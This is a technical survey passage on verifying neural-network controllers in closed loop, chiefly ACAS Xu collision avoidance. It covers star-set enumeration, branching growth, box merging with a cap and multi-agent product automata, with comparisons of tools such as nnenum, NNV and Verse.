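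For each command, a verifier can try to prove that at every state in the set, at least one other command scores better. Li and colleagues' format allows such "at least one of these is positive" conditions, and the better command may differ between pieces of the set. If the verifier proves the condition, it removes the command from the list of possible commands. If it finds a state where the network chooses the command, or where the command ties for best, the command stays. The command also has to stay if the time limit expires first, because the result is inconclusive.

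The tool accepts only boxes as input sets, but sets of reachable states are often slanted or curved. A verifier can still use such a set by placing a box around it and proving that every state in the box either lies outside the set or satisfies the claim. The tool also supports square roots and arctangents, so the same calculation can include ACAS Xu's conversion from Cartesian to polar coordinates. Including the conversion preserves the connection between the intruder's distance and direction.

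### Star sets and exact enumeration

Star sets let a verifier find the possible commands exactly. A star consists of a centre *c*, some vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₘ and a list of linear inequalities. It contains all points *c* + *α*₁*v*₁ + … + *α*ₘ*v*ₘ whose coefficients satisfy the inequalities. Passing a star through a layer's weighted sums changes only the centre and the vectors, and cutting it along a flat boundary only adds an inequality. Both operations are exact. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that ReluVal's symbolic bounds also correspond to star sets, with the network's inputs as the coefficients.

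Exact analysis splits the star in two at each unstable node. It leaves the part where the node's input is positive unchanged, and sets the node's output to zero on the part where the input is negative. In the small network above, the cuts for *h* and *k* at 0 and 0.5 create three pieces. The score difference is 0.2 on the left piece, *x* + 0.2 on the middle one and 0.7 on the right one. It is positive on all three, so exact analysis also excludes command 2.

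In general, each final piece has one activation pattern, and all its scores are linear in the star's coefficients. The verifier adds the inequalities that make the network pick command *i* and checks whether any point in the piece satisfies them. This is a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. If such a point exists in any piece, the command is possible. The coefficients also link the scores to the original inputs, so the verifier can find where in the set the network picks the command.

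Exact analysis can produce up to 2^*N* stars for a network with *N* hidden nodes, although it produces far fewer when most nodes are stable. A relaxed star instead encloses each unstable node's output in a triangle, using one additional coefficient and three inequalities. The verifier then has only one star to handle, but the result is no longer exact. The triangle keeps both lower bounds, 0 and *z*, whereas linear relaxation uses a single lower line.

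The tool nnenum combines the two. It starts with fast over-approximations and cuts the set at individual nodes only when the result is inconclusive. If necessary, it continues cutting until no node is approximated, which makes the analysis exact. Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues use nnenum in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers* to find the possible ACAS Xu advisories, which they pass to Verse, a library that computes how the aircraft move.

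### Passing on the whole set or cutting it

When several commands are possible, the verifier can continue with the whole set under each one, or it can cut the set along the decision boundary and continue under each command with only the states where the network picks it.

The previous section's example of a point on a line shows the difference. At each decision, the point starts moving right if it is below 0.5 and left otherwise, and it continues at speed 1 for one unit of time. Suppose the verifier knows that the point lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

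| | Whole set | Cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| After moving right | 1.2 to 1.8 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| After moving left | −0.8 to −0.2 | −0.5 to −0.2 |
| One period later, from the right | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| One period later, from the left | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

If the unsafe states begin at 1.6, only the analysis with the cut proves the system safe. The whole-set analysis includes a move right from 0.8, where the network would actually choose left. It also ends with two copies of the original set, both of which branch again, while each piece of the cut set leads to only one command.

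Passing on the whole set takes little computation and works with any shape. Clavière and colleagues do this with boxes, which cannot represent a slanted cut exactly. Their analysis proved 90.3% of the initial states safe in about 12 days. We can't tell from that figure how many of the remaining cases went unproved because of spurious commands or uncut boxes, since the method also merges boxes to limit their number.

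Cutting the set of states preserves the link between state and command, but it requires shapes that can have slanted faces, and one command's region may consist of many pieces. In ACAS Xu, an exact cut would produce curved pieces, because pre-processing makes the boundaries curved when expressed in Cartesian positions.

Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues applied both strategies to the same ten encounters in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. The tool NNV paired the whole set with each possible advisory. The tool nnenum first used a fast over-approximation to check whether more than one advisory was possible, and if so, split the set into pieces with one advisory each. Both tools verified all ten encounters, but nnenum took 172 seconds on average, while NNV took 140,819 seconds, or about 39 hours.

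The ratio of more than 800 reflects other differences between the tools as well as the benefit of cutting. NNV had to divide the initial set in advance, and it computed the aircraft's motion from nine non-linear equations. nnenum divided sets only when needed and approximated the motion and the coordinate conversion with linear formulas fitted to simulations. The linear approximation is much faster, but it is sound only if the verifier also accounts for its error.

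The tools also disagreed in two encounters. At one step of a head-on approach, nnenum found that only "clear of conflict" was possible, while NNV found that "weak right" was possible too. The tools' ordinary simulations also differed, by an average of 72 feet in the ownship's sideways position. The disagreement therefore probably comes at least partly from the models of the aircraft's motion, so "weak right" is not necessarily spurious.

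### Jiang's staircase function

Jiang's thesis at RWTH Aachen University studies a different kind of classifier. Its networks output a single number, and a staircase function rounds it to the nearest permitted value. The thermostat network has the permitted values 0 for off and 15 for on, so the step is at 7.5. A second network controls a simplified nuclear reactor with two cooling rods. Its permitted values are 0 for shutdown, 50 for no rod, 56 for rod 1 and 60 for rod 2, with steps at 25, 53 and 58.

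The method computes exact stars through the hidden layers and then finds the lowest and highest output of each star. It lists the commands for those two outputs and every command between them. For example, if the output runs from 52 to 59, the list contains "no rod", "rod 1" and "rod 2".

A ReLU network is a continuous function, so if its output is 52 at one state in a box and 59 at another, it takes every value between them somewhere in the box. The commands in between are therefore possible too, and including them is not an over-approximation. As the state changes gradually, the network cannot switch from no rod to rod 2 without passing through a region where it picks rod 1. This limitation comes from placing the commands on a single number line, and a network with one score per command can switch directly between any two.

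The method encloses the reachable states in a box before each decision and passes the whole set to every listed command. In Jiang's thermostat test, the simulated temperatures stayed within the safe range, but the computed range crossed the lower limit between times 0.8 and 1.4. Jiang attributes the crossing to passing on the whole set.

The reactor result was also inconclusive. At time 10, the temperature range contained one of the network's decision boundaries, and the analysis split into branches for no rod, rod 1 and rod 2. With both rods out, the temperature *x* follows *x′* = 0.1*x* − 50, so once a computed branch falls below 500 degrees, it keeps cooling whichever command is chosen. The computed states reached both the upper and the lower unsafe regions within 17 time units, although the simulated trajectories stayed safe.

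More precise shapes helped only in one of the two cases:

| | Boxes | Polytopes stored as corners |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, mean running time | 0.9 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Thermostat, area of computed temperatures over time | 11.1 | 6.8 |
| Reactor, mean running time | 7.0 seconds | 93.4 seconds |
| Reactor, area of computed temperatures over time | 8,227 | 8,088 |

For the reactor, using polytopes took 13 times as long and reduced the area by less than 2%. The analysis of each network was exact, so the lost precision must have come from other steps, such as the enclosing boxes and the uncut sets.

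### Worst-case hardness

Like other questions about a single evaluation, finding the possible commands is NP-complete. A standard NP-complete problem is deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "*a* is true or *b* is true or *c* is false". A network can encode this problem in its choice of command.

Each variable is an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the node max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. Each variable also contributes a term *a* − max(0, 2*a* − 1), which is zero only if *a* is exactly 0 or 1. Score 1 is the sum of these terms and the node outputs for all the clauses, and score 2 is zero. The smaller score wins, and ties go to command 1. No term in the sum is ever negative, so the network picks command 1 only when every term is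 zero, which happens when the inputs are an assignment that satisfies all the clauses. Determining whether command 1 is possible therefore solves the original problem, even though the network has only one hidden layer.

The encoding needs one input per variable, so hard cases have many inputs. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which makes splitting the input box practical. Enumeration would better suit a network with hundreds of inputs but few unstable nodes. Bak and Tran avoid analyzing the network over sets by rounding the states and running the network on the rounded values.

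### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and rounding can make a bound wrong. The ReluVal paper gives the example of a node with outputs between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002. If the computer keeps only seven decimal places, both bounds become zero. A weight of 1,000 in the next layer should turn them into 0.00001 and 0.00002, but they stay at zero. ReluVal prevents this with outward rounding, which always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the computed range still contains the true one.

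The developers found that some of Reluplex's counterexamples for ACAS Xu were false because of rounding, so they removed two networks from one comparison. A false counterexample wastes time, but it is worse here for the verifier to drop a command that the network can choose, which happens if rounding makes a slightly negative score difference look positive. Numerical problems can also stop an analysis, as happened when Jiang tried to analyse the reactor with polytopes stored as lists of faces.

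Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculation, but the controller's software also rounds. When two scores are nearly equal, the software may pick a command whose exact score is slightly worse than the best. To prove a property of the deployed controller, the verifier must therefore keep every command whose score is within the software's possible rounding error of the best score.

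## How fast do the branches multiply for a single controlled agent?

Once a verifier can list the commands possible from a set of states, it can follow the closed loop forward one control period at a time. Each additional command on the list starts a new branch, which can split again at the next decision.

### The forward loop

The verifier starts with one or more symbolic states that together contain every initial state. In each control period, it does the following for each symbolic state:

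1. It propagates the set for one period under the command in force. This gives one enclosure of all states during the period and a tighter enclosure of the states at its end.
2. It checks whether the first enclosure overlaps the dangerous states. If it does, the safety proof fails for this case.
3. It runs the analysis of the network and lists the possible commands.
4. It creates one successor per command, which pairs the set at the end of the period with that command.

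The successors are the symbolic states for the next period. Clavière and colleagues use the set at the start of the period in step 3 because of the one-period delay. If commands take effect at once, step 3 uses the set at the end.

Step 1 must cover every instant, including those between the points where a computer evaluates the differential equation. Clavière and colleagues use validated simulation, which guesses a box and then checks that the state stays inside it. Suppose *x′ = −x*, *x* starts between 1 and 2, and the time step is 0.1. The guess is that *x* stays between 0.8 and 2. In that range the slope lies between −2 and −0.8, so during the step *x* cannot rise and can fall by at most 0.2, which keeps it between 0.8 and 2. A fixed-point theorem makes this a valid proof, even though the check assumes the guess.

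The verifier can now use this box to calculate the end of the step more precisely. Euler's method, the simplest way to integrate an equation numerically, multiplies *x* by 0.9. Its error is half the squared time step times *x″*. Here *x″* equals *x*, so the error lies between 0.004 and 0.01. Adding it to Euler's result gives a range from 0.904 to 1.810, compared with a true range of 0.905 to 1.810.

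Clavière and colleagues divide each one-second period into ten such steps, because a single box around the whole second contains many positions that the intruder never occupies. If the intruder flies in a straight line, moving 1,300 feet along one axis and 420 along the other, one box around its path covers 546,000 square feet. Ten boxes, each around a tenth of the path, cover 54,600 square feet in total.

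Computing the physical motion can take up most of the running time. Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues (2022) compared several tools in *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques* and found that NNV spent 95% of its time on the physical motion and 5% on the networks. Each new branch adds running time mainly because the verifier has to propagate another set.

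### From the worst case to the branching factor

With *P* commands, a symbolic state has at most *P* successors at each decision, so one initial symbolic state can lead to up to *P^q* command sequences after *q* decisions. ACAS Xu has five advisories, so 20 decisions allow up to 5²⁰ sequences, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. Checking them all at one millisecond each would take about 3,000 years.

The count gets that high only if every command is possible from every set. In practice, most sets allow only one or two. The branching factor *b* is the average number of successors per symbolic state, so *q* decisions produce roughly *b^q* branches.

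| Branching factor | Branches after 20 decisions | Branches after 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7 | 13,800 |
| 1.5 | 3,300 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2 | 1 million | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 5 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 7.9 × 10⁶⁹ |

A branching factor of 1.1 means, for example, that nine out of ten symbolic states have one successor and the tenth has two. This growth is manageable over 20 decisions, but 100 decisions produce about 13,800 branches, and the verifier has to propagate about 138,000 symbolic states in total. Halving the control period doubles the number of decisions in the same time, so *b* would have to fall to its square root, for example from 1.21 to 1.1, to keep the number of branches the same.

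A set has one successor if it lies inside a single decision region and the bounds on the scores are tight enough to show it. Small sets are therefore less likely to branch. On a line with decision boundaries spaced *d* apart, a randomly placed interval of width *w* crosses *w/d* boundaries on average, so the branching factor *b* is about 1 + *w/d*. If the interval is a tenth as wide as a decision region, *b* is about 1.1.

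Real sets, however, are not placed at random. A thermostat, for example, keeps the temperature near its switching thresholds, so its sets keep returning to a decision boundary. Sets also tend to widen during the analysis, because trajectories can spread apart and each enclosure adds states that the system never enters. A wider set crosses more boundaries, and applying each of several commands to the whole set widens the computed range further.

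Jiang measured the branching in the thermostat and reactor tests described in the previous section. The thermostat analysis had a mean branching factor of 1.16 and reached at most 12 branches by step 20. The reactor analysis had a mean of 1.35, but its growth was uneven. It had a single branch for the first ten steps and 38 branches six steps later, a factor of about 1.8 per step. At that rate, ten more steps would have produced about 16,000 branches. The thermostat's branching factor tended to fall over time, while the reactor's tended to rise, so the first few steps of an analysis are a poor guide to how much computation it will eventually need.

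The precision of the sets can determine whether an analysis finishes. The 2022 comparison included VCAS, a collision-avoidance system that issues vertical advisories. NNV did better on it than SAMBA, the tool that implements Clavière and colleagues' method. Clavière and colleagues attribute this to NNV's tighter sets, which prevented a combinatorial explosion in the number of paths. But a third tool, VENMAS, did worst on the hard VCAS problems with long time horizons, even though it represents the problem exactly. It also requires linear dynamics, so it could not handle ACAS Xu.

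### Branching for the point on a line

The point on a line from the earlier sections shows how quickly a loose analysis can branch. The network picks right below 0.5 and left from 0.5 upward, and commands take effect at once. Suppose the point starts between 0.2 and 0.9 and the control period is 0.2, so the point moves 0.2 per period. The table compares passing the whole set to the branch for each possible command with splitting the set at 0.5 first. It doesn't show whether each range includes its endpoints.

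| | Whole sets | Cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| After one period | 0.4 to 1.1; 0.0 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.7; 0.3 to 0.7 |
| After two periods | 0.6 to 1.3; 0.2 to 0.9; 0.2 to 0.9; −0.2 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.7; 0.3 to 0.5; 0.5 to 0.7; 0.3 to 0.5 |

After two periods, the whole-set analysis has four boxes that together span −0.2 to 1.3. With the cut, every state lies between 0.3 and 0.7 from the end of the first period onward. After two periods, each of the four pieces lies entirely on one side of 0.5. Apart from endpoints, no piece is split at any later decision, so the branching factor falls to 1.

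Two of the four boxes in the whole-set analysis are identical, because moving right and then left gives the same box as moving left and then right. If the verifier keeps both copies, it repeats the same work in every later period. The number of boxes then grows from 4 to 7, 13 and 23, and reaches 158,970 after 20 periods, a branching factor of about 1.8. These boxes occupy only three different positions: −0.2 to 0.5, 0.2 to 0.9, and 0.6 to 1.3.

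Removing duplicates therefore eliminates nearly all the work without losing precision. This works here because the network's output doesn't depend on the previous command. In ACAS Xu, two identical boxes with different advisories in force would not be duplicates.

Merging boxes that differ reduces the count further but adds states. Suppose the verifier keeps only one box per command. After the first period, both commands are possible from both boxes, so the verifier merges 0.4 to 1.1 with 0.0 to 0.7 and passes the range 0.0 to 1.1 to each command. The merged range is −0.2 to 1.3 one period later and −0.4 to 1.5 the period after that. It grows by 0.2 at each end every period, without limit.

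If the unsafe states begin at 1.6, this analysis reaches them in the fourth period and so can't prove the system safe. The whole-set analysis without merging never goes above 1.3, so it would prove the system safe. The real point never goes above 0.9.

### Merging with a cap

Clavière and colleagues merge symbolic states only when there are too many. They set a cap on the number that the verifier may keep and apply it at every decision:

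1. If the number of symbolic states exceeds the cap, the verifier groups them by command.
2. Within each group, it computes the distance between the centres of every pair of boxes.
3. It takes the closest pair found in any group and replaces it with the smallest box that contains both, paired with the same command.
4. It repeats this until the number of symbolic states no longer exceeds the cap.

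The new box contains everything in the two old ones, so the analysis remains sound.

Symbolic states can merge only if they have the same command, because a box covering both "weak left" and "strong right" would have no single flow or network.

This rule also means that the cap must be at least *P*. If all *P* commands are possible, merging can only reduce each group to one box, which leaves *P* symbolic states. With a cap of four for ACAS Xu, the procedure could end up with five boxes, each with a different advisory, and have no pair left to merge.

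With the cap, computation time grows at most linearly with the number of decisions, provided that each propagation and each network analysis takes a bounded amount of time. If the cap is 5, the verifier propagates at most five symbolic states per period. These have at most 25 successors, which it merges back to at most five. Over 20 periods, it propagates at most 100 symbolic states from each starting set, compared with a worst case of 2.4 × 10¹³ without merging.

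A higher cap preserves more precision but takes more time. For the point on a line, a cap of 2 forces merges that make the range grow without limit. With a cap of 5, the range stays between −0.4 and 1.3. Identical boxes merge first because the distance between them is zero, and five symbolic states are enough to hold every remaining combination of box and command. Realistic systems rarely produce exact duplicates, so some loss of precision is hard to avoid.

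The choice of distance also affects how much precision the analysis loses. The distance between two boxes' centres ignores their shapes. It can be zero for a box 1 unit wide and 0.1 high and another 0.1 wide and 1 high. Together these boxes would cover an area of 0.19, but the smallest box around both would cover an area of 1.

Another weakness is that the distance, as Clavière and colleagues define it, combines differences in feet and radians without rescaling them. A 30-degree difference in heading is about 0.52 radians, so it counts for no more than a difference of about six inches in position. Two boxes in nearly the same place with headings 30 degrees apart would therefore be among the first to merge. But after one second, two intruders flying at 600 feet per second on those headings would be about 310 feet apart, and the merged box has to cover both intruders and every heading in between.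 Measuring how much volume a merge adds would avoid the problem with shapes, and rescaling the variables would reduce the problem with units.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

Clavière and colleagues applied the method to encounters at a single altitude, with the ownship flying at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. An encounter begins when the intruder crosses the 8,000-foot circle that marks the sensor range, with "clear of conflict" as the active command. The verifier has to show that the intruder never comes within 500 feet of the ownship and that it leaves the circle within 20 seconds.

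They could not start from a single box, because a box that contains the whole circle also contains its centre, where the aircraft have already collided. So they cut the circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet and divided the intruder's possible headings at each arc into 316 intervals of 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. They enclosed each of the resulting 629 × 316 = 198,764 cells in its own box. The cells are independent, so a computer can analyse many in parallel. The cap of 5, the lowest that five advisories allow, applied to each cell separately.

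If the proof failed for a cell, the verifier halved its box along both position coordinates and the heading, which gave eight smaller boxes, and tried again on each. It could split each of these once more. A single cell could therefore require up to 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 analyses.

Each smaller box proved safe counts in proportion to its share of the cell. If the verifier proved six of the eight boxes safe after the first split, and then ten of the 16 boxes made by splitting the other two, the cell would be 6/8 + 10/64, or about 91%, proved. The 90.3% in the previous section uses this measure. That run took about 12 days on a machine with two 12-core processors. The percentage is approximate because the boxes are slightly larger than the arcs they enclose, and some of the smaller boxes may contain no actual starting positions.

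The result is strong for the initial states it covers, since it applies to every starting position and heading in the proved boxes and to every instant of the encounter. But it covers only a small part of the system's operating range, which Bak and Tran list as 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship, 0 to 1,200 for the intruder, and distances up to 60,760 feet. Dividing both speed ranges into bands of 100 feet per second gives 132 combinations. At 12 days each, proving them all on the same machine would take more than four years, even if uncertain speeds made no cell harder to prove.

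### Where the proof failed

The unproved 9.7% corresponds to about 19,300 cells. Unproved cells were most common for intruders approaching from the front left and front right, where the verifier proved about 75% of the initial states safe. It proved between 85% and 100% safe elsewhere. Results for left and right were roughly symmetrical, as one would expect from the geometry.

The same regions took up most of the computing time. A 500-foot stretch of the circle in these regions needed about 50,000 seconds, compared with 1,000 seconds or less elsewhere. About 20 such stretches would account for the 12 days. Repeated splitting explains part of the difference, since a cell that fails can need 73 analyses and a cell that succeeds at once needs one.

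Clavière and colleagues suggest that the most critical encounters come from the left or right, not straight ahead. The pattern could also arise because side encounters last longer. If both aircraft fly straight, a head-on intruder reaches the ownship after about six seconds. An intruder that appears 60 degrees to the right of the ownship's nose, on a heading 40 degrees to the left of the ownship's, passes within 500 feet after about 18 seconds. The verifier has to follow this encounter through about three times as many decisions before the closest approach, with more opportunities to branch and merge. The intruder would also need about 35 seconds to leave the circle, which is longer than the 20-second horizon. The ownship's turns change these times, but some side encounters may run past the horizon without ever becoming dangerous.

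An unproved cell does not necessarily contain a real collision. The computed sets may reach the collision circle only because of loose boxes, spurious commands or merging. They may also stay clear of the circle, but the verifier cannot show that the intruder leaves sensor range within 20 seconds. The coverage figure does not separate these cases, and Clavière and colleagues left the search for real collisions to future work. Some unproved cells could contain real failures, since Bak and Tran found actual collisions in the same networks under other conditions.

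An incomplete proof can still be useful in operation because it shows which cells remain unproved. Clavière and colleagues propose a monitor that checks the intruder's position and heading when it first comes into range and switches to a more robust controller if the encounter starts in an unproved cell. The monitor would have to treat all unproved cells alike, so it would also switch in encounters that the network handles safely. The researchers also suggest using the unproved regions to choose new training data. Retraining would change the decision regions, so the verifier would have to repeat the analysis for the proved cells too.

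## How does the number of modes grow when several agents are composed?

In the ACAS Xu analyses so far, only the ownship chose its commands, while the intruder flew straight. If the intruder also has a controller, the verifier has to track the commands of both aircraft. With five advisories each, two aircraft have 25 possible combinations, and each additional aircraft multiplies that number by five.

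### The product automaton

The usual way to model several agents is to combine their automata into a single one, the product automaton. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Verse*, define it for the multi-agent library of that name. If agent *i* has the continuous states *Xᵢ* and the modes *Dᵢ*, the product has the continuous states *X* and the joint modes *D*:

*X = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ* and *D = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ*

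A state of the product lists every agent's continuous variables, and a joint mode lists every agent's mode. While the joint mode stays the same, each agent follows its own flow. The agents influence one another only at jumps, through guards that can depend on an agent's sensor readings of the others.

Composing several agents adds their numbers of continuous variables but multiplies their numbers of modes. Suppose each aircraft flies at a fixed speed, its continuous state consists of two coordinates and a heading, and its mode is the advisory in force. With *P* possible advisories per aircraft, a system of *n* aircraft has 3*n* continuous variables and *Pⁿ* joint modes.

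| Aircraft | Continuous variables | Joint modes | Joint modes that differ in one aircraft's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 25 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 125 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 625 | 16 |
| 10 | 30 | 9,765,625 | 40 |

If commands take effect one period late and each mode also records the pending command, an aircraft has up to 25 modes. Two aircraft then have up to 625 joint modes, and ten have up to about 9.5 × 10¹³.

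A better choice of coordinates can reduce the number of variables but not the number of modes. For two aircraft, the relative coordinates used earlier still work, and only the equation for the relative heading changes, to *ψ′ = w − u*, where *u* is the ownship's turn rate and *w* is the intruder's. Three variables are enough, but the pair (*u*, *w*) can take 25 values, each with its own flow.

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe observe in *Neural Abstractions* (2022) that tools for hybrid automata are designed for models that rarely have more than a hundred discrete states. A model of three ACAS Xu aircraft already has more, but at least one tool can handle far larger models. In *Verse* (2026), Li, Braught and colleagues ran the tool JuliaReach on an automaton for two cars changing lanes, with 11,025 joint modes and 122,580 transitions, and it finished in about four minutes. The Verse tool, which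 creates joint modes only when it reaches them, visited five.

Adding agents multiplies the modes only when the agents make discrete choices. *Distributed Autonomous Systems (Benchmark Proposal)* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) presents 12 models of robot formations with two to ten robots. Each robot's controller is a formula rather than a neural network, and it continuously adjusts the robot's motion to its neighbours' positions and velocities. If the communication links are fixed, a single mode can describe a formation of any size. Tran and colleagues analysed only the two-robot case and proved that the robots don't collide.

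### Possible modes, reached modes and paths

A system may reach only some of its possible joint modes. The number of paths, or sequences of joint modes over time, can be far larger than the number of possible joint modes.

Verse's basic algorithm applies the forward loop from the previous section to joint modes. It builds a tree of symbolic states level by level, up to a chosen depth, starting from a root that pairs the initial set with the initial joint mode. For each guard that a set overlaps, the algorithm adds a child with the new joint mode, so it lists only the joint modes that some branch reaches.

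The 2026 article by Li and colleagues measures how much this saves on a line of braking vehicles. Each vehicle has three modes: cruising, braking and stopped. The first vehicle brakes at time zero, and each of the others brakes when a vehicle ahead is within 18 metres. Verse and JuliaReach both proved that no vehicle comes within 1 metre of the one in front.

| Vehicles | Possible joint modes | Joint modes Verse reached | Verse, seconds | JuliaReach, seconds |
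|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 1.8 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 7 | 6.2 | 242.6 |
| 4 | 81 | 11 | 21.5 | 446.8 |

The reached modes follow a pattern in which the vehicles at the front have stopped, the next ones are braking, and the rest are still cruising. At least one braking vehicle separates any stopped vehicle from any cruising one. For *n* vehicles, *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + 1 joint modes fit this pattern, which gives exactly 4, 7 and 11 for two, three and four vehicles. If the pattern continued, ten vehicles would reach 56 of the 59,049 joint modes.

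Collision avoidance has no such fixed order. A braking vehicle never returns to cruising, but an ACAS Xu aircraft can switch from any advisory to any other. The number of joint modes reached depends on the encounter and on how small the verifier keeps its reachable sets.

Verse's running time rose about 3.4-fold with each additional vehicle, while the number of reached modes rose less than twofold. This may be partly because separate branches of the tree can visit the same joint mode. The same thing happened with the point on a line, where two modes led to 158,970 boxes. Two ACAS Xu aircraft have 25 joint modes, so 20 joint decisions allow up to 25²⁰ paths, or about 9.1 × 10²⁷.

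The number of reached modes also depends on the verifier's precision. Verse can use different programs to compute the continuous motion. In a three-car scenario on an imported road map, it reached 7 discrete states with DryVR and 49 with NeuReach, whose looser sets overlapped guards that the tighter sets missed. The running time rose from 41 to 2,003 seconds, partly because NeuReach trains a network for each mode. A low count can also be misleading, because Verse stops at the first safety violation. On a curved road, adding sensor noise reduced the count from four states to one, but only because the violation came sooner.

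Verse's largest test in this series had seven cars and 37 discrete states, and took 90 seconds on a laptop. But the number of cars is a poor guide to the number of decisions. In the three-car scenario on straight lanes, for example, only one car reacts to the others. A car that never switches modes adds continuous variables but doesn't multiply the joint modes.

### Switching together or one at a time

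If all agents decide at the same tick, a symbolic state can have *Pⁿ* successors. After *q* decisions there can be *P^(nq)* paths.

Verse instead lets exactly one agent change its mode in each transition. When two aircraft switch at the same instant, the automaton makes two jumps with no time between them. Suppose both aircraft start with "clear of conflict", and the first switches to "strong left" and the second to "strong right". The automaton can pass through either (strong left, clear of conflict) or (clear of conflict, strong right) before reaching (strong left, strong right).

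This rule makes each jump simpler, but it doesn't reduce the number of joint commands the agents can end up with. It can also add work. If three agents each have one new command, they can switch in six orders. A tree that doesn't merge duplicates needs 15 vertices to represent these orders, whereas a joint switch needs one. For ten agents, the tree needs about 9.9 million vertices.

The order in which agents jump makes no difference if no agent's jump changes anything that another agent observes. Li and colleagues prove this for jumps that reset continuous variables, showing that every order then leads to the same state as a simultaneous switch. If another agent does observe a change, Verse explores all the orders, which is still sound but can add states that simultaneous switching would never produce.

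An observed mode can have the same effect as an observed variable. Suppose a car changes lanes when any car in its own lane is 6 to 8 metres ahead, a rule similar to the one in Li and colleagues' highway example. Cars A, B and C drive in one lane, 7 metres apart, with A at the back and C in front. If A switches first, B still has C ahead of it and switches too. If B switches first, it is no longer in A's lane, so A stays where it is. If cars switch simultaneously, both A and B change lanes.

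The order of simultaneous decisions cannot matter for the ACAS Xu networks. Each network reads positions, headings, speeds and its own aircraft's previous advisory, but not the other aircraft's advisory, and switching an advisory does not immediately change any position, heading or speed.

Verse requires every jump to change the agent's mode, which creates a different difficulty for a sampled controller, because it often repeats its previous command. Li and colleagues describe two remedies. The first adds a mode variable that alternates at every tick, so each sample counts as a jump. The second puts the whole controller inside the flow, so the agent stays in one mode and changes of command are not jumps in the automaton.

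They compared the two on a small system with a position and a velocity, whose controller ran 100 times per second. In one version, the controller could output only multiples of 0.05, so it effectively picked from a list. With one jump per sample, the analysis took 10 seconds and the final set was 128 times as wide as the initial one. With the controller inside the flow, the analysis took 0.6 seconds and the final set was 3.5 times as wide.

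ACAS Xu's commands differ by much more than those steps of 0.05, so that method can't always avoid the branches. At 700 feet per second, one second of strong left and one second of strong right leave an aircraft about 37 feet apart sideways, with headings that differ by 6 degrees. A single box that covers both turns also covers flying straight on, so in a head-on encounter it would include a path that doesn't avoid the intruder, even though either turn might.

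### How branching factors combine

If several agents branch independently, their branching factors *b* multiply. For three agents with *b* = 1.1, the joint factor is 1.1³ = 1.331.

| Agents, each with *b* = 1.1 | Joint factor | Branches after 20 decisions | Branches after 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 7 | 13,800 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 45 | 190 million |
| 3 | 1.331 | 304 | 2.6 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 2.59 | 190 million | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ |

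Agents that react to the same encounter probably don't branch independently. Suppose each of two agents has two successors in one out of ten symbolic states and one successor otherwise. If their branching is independent, the joint factor is 1.21. If they always branch in the same symbolic states, they have four joint successors in one case out of ten and one otherwise, so the average factor is 1.3. After 20 decisions, this gives about 190 branches instead of 45. Two aircraft on a collision course are likely to approach their decision boundaries at about the same time, so the table may underestimate the number of branches for them.

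By contrast, each agent adds only one network analysis per branch in each period, because the verifier can analyse the agents' networks separately and then combine the lists of possible commands. If three agents each have two possible commands, three analyses produce eight successors, and the verifier doesn't have to test all 125 joint commands. But each successor needs three analyses of its own in the next period, so the total still grows with the number of branches.

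ACAS Xu's networks process one intruder at a time. Each of *n* aircraft has *n* − 1 intruders, so each symbolic state requires *n*(*n* − 1) network analyses, or 90 for ten aircraft. The model also needs a rule for combining an aircraft's scores for different intruders into one advisory.

### Merging with several aircraft

With one agent, the cap on symbolic states must be at least the number of commands, *P*, because only boxes with the same command can merge. With *n* agents, boxes can merge only if every agent's command matches, so a box for (strong left, weak right) cannot merge with one for (strong left, weak left). The cap must therefore be at least *Pⁿ*, which is 25 for two ACAS Xu aircraft and 125 for three.

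Over 20 periods, the smallest permitted cap limits the verifier to 100 propagated symbolic states for one controlled aircraft, 500 for two, 2,500 for three and about 195 million for ten. This limit grows linearly with the number of periods but exponentially with the number of aircraft, since each additional aircraft multiplies it by five. The verifier must also merge more states as aircraft are added. With two aircraft, 25 symbolic states can have up to 625 successors.

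Clavière and colleagues suggest extending their method to several equipped aircraft. They expect that the model and procedure will need only slight changes, and that evaluating several controllers will be straightforward if all the controllers execute in the same time interval.

The verifier propagates all the aircraft together, analyses each network, and creates one successor for every combination of possible commands. The whole analysis is sound if each step is sound.

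With two equipped aircraft, the analysis can use the same initial cells, because the relative position and heading still describe the encounter, but the limit on symbolic states per cell rises from 100 to 500. If the running time rose in proportion, the 12-day analysis would take about 60 days. The second aircraft's turns would also create more branches to merge, so more cells might fail and need splitting.

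A third aircraft also makes the number of initial states a problem. If both intruders cross the 8,000-foot circle at the same moment, each can start in any of the 198,764 cells, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁰ combinations. The original analysis took about 5.2 seconds per cell on a 24-core machine. At that rate, the combinations would take about 6,500 years, even before allowing for the higher cap.

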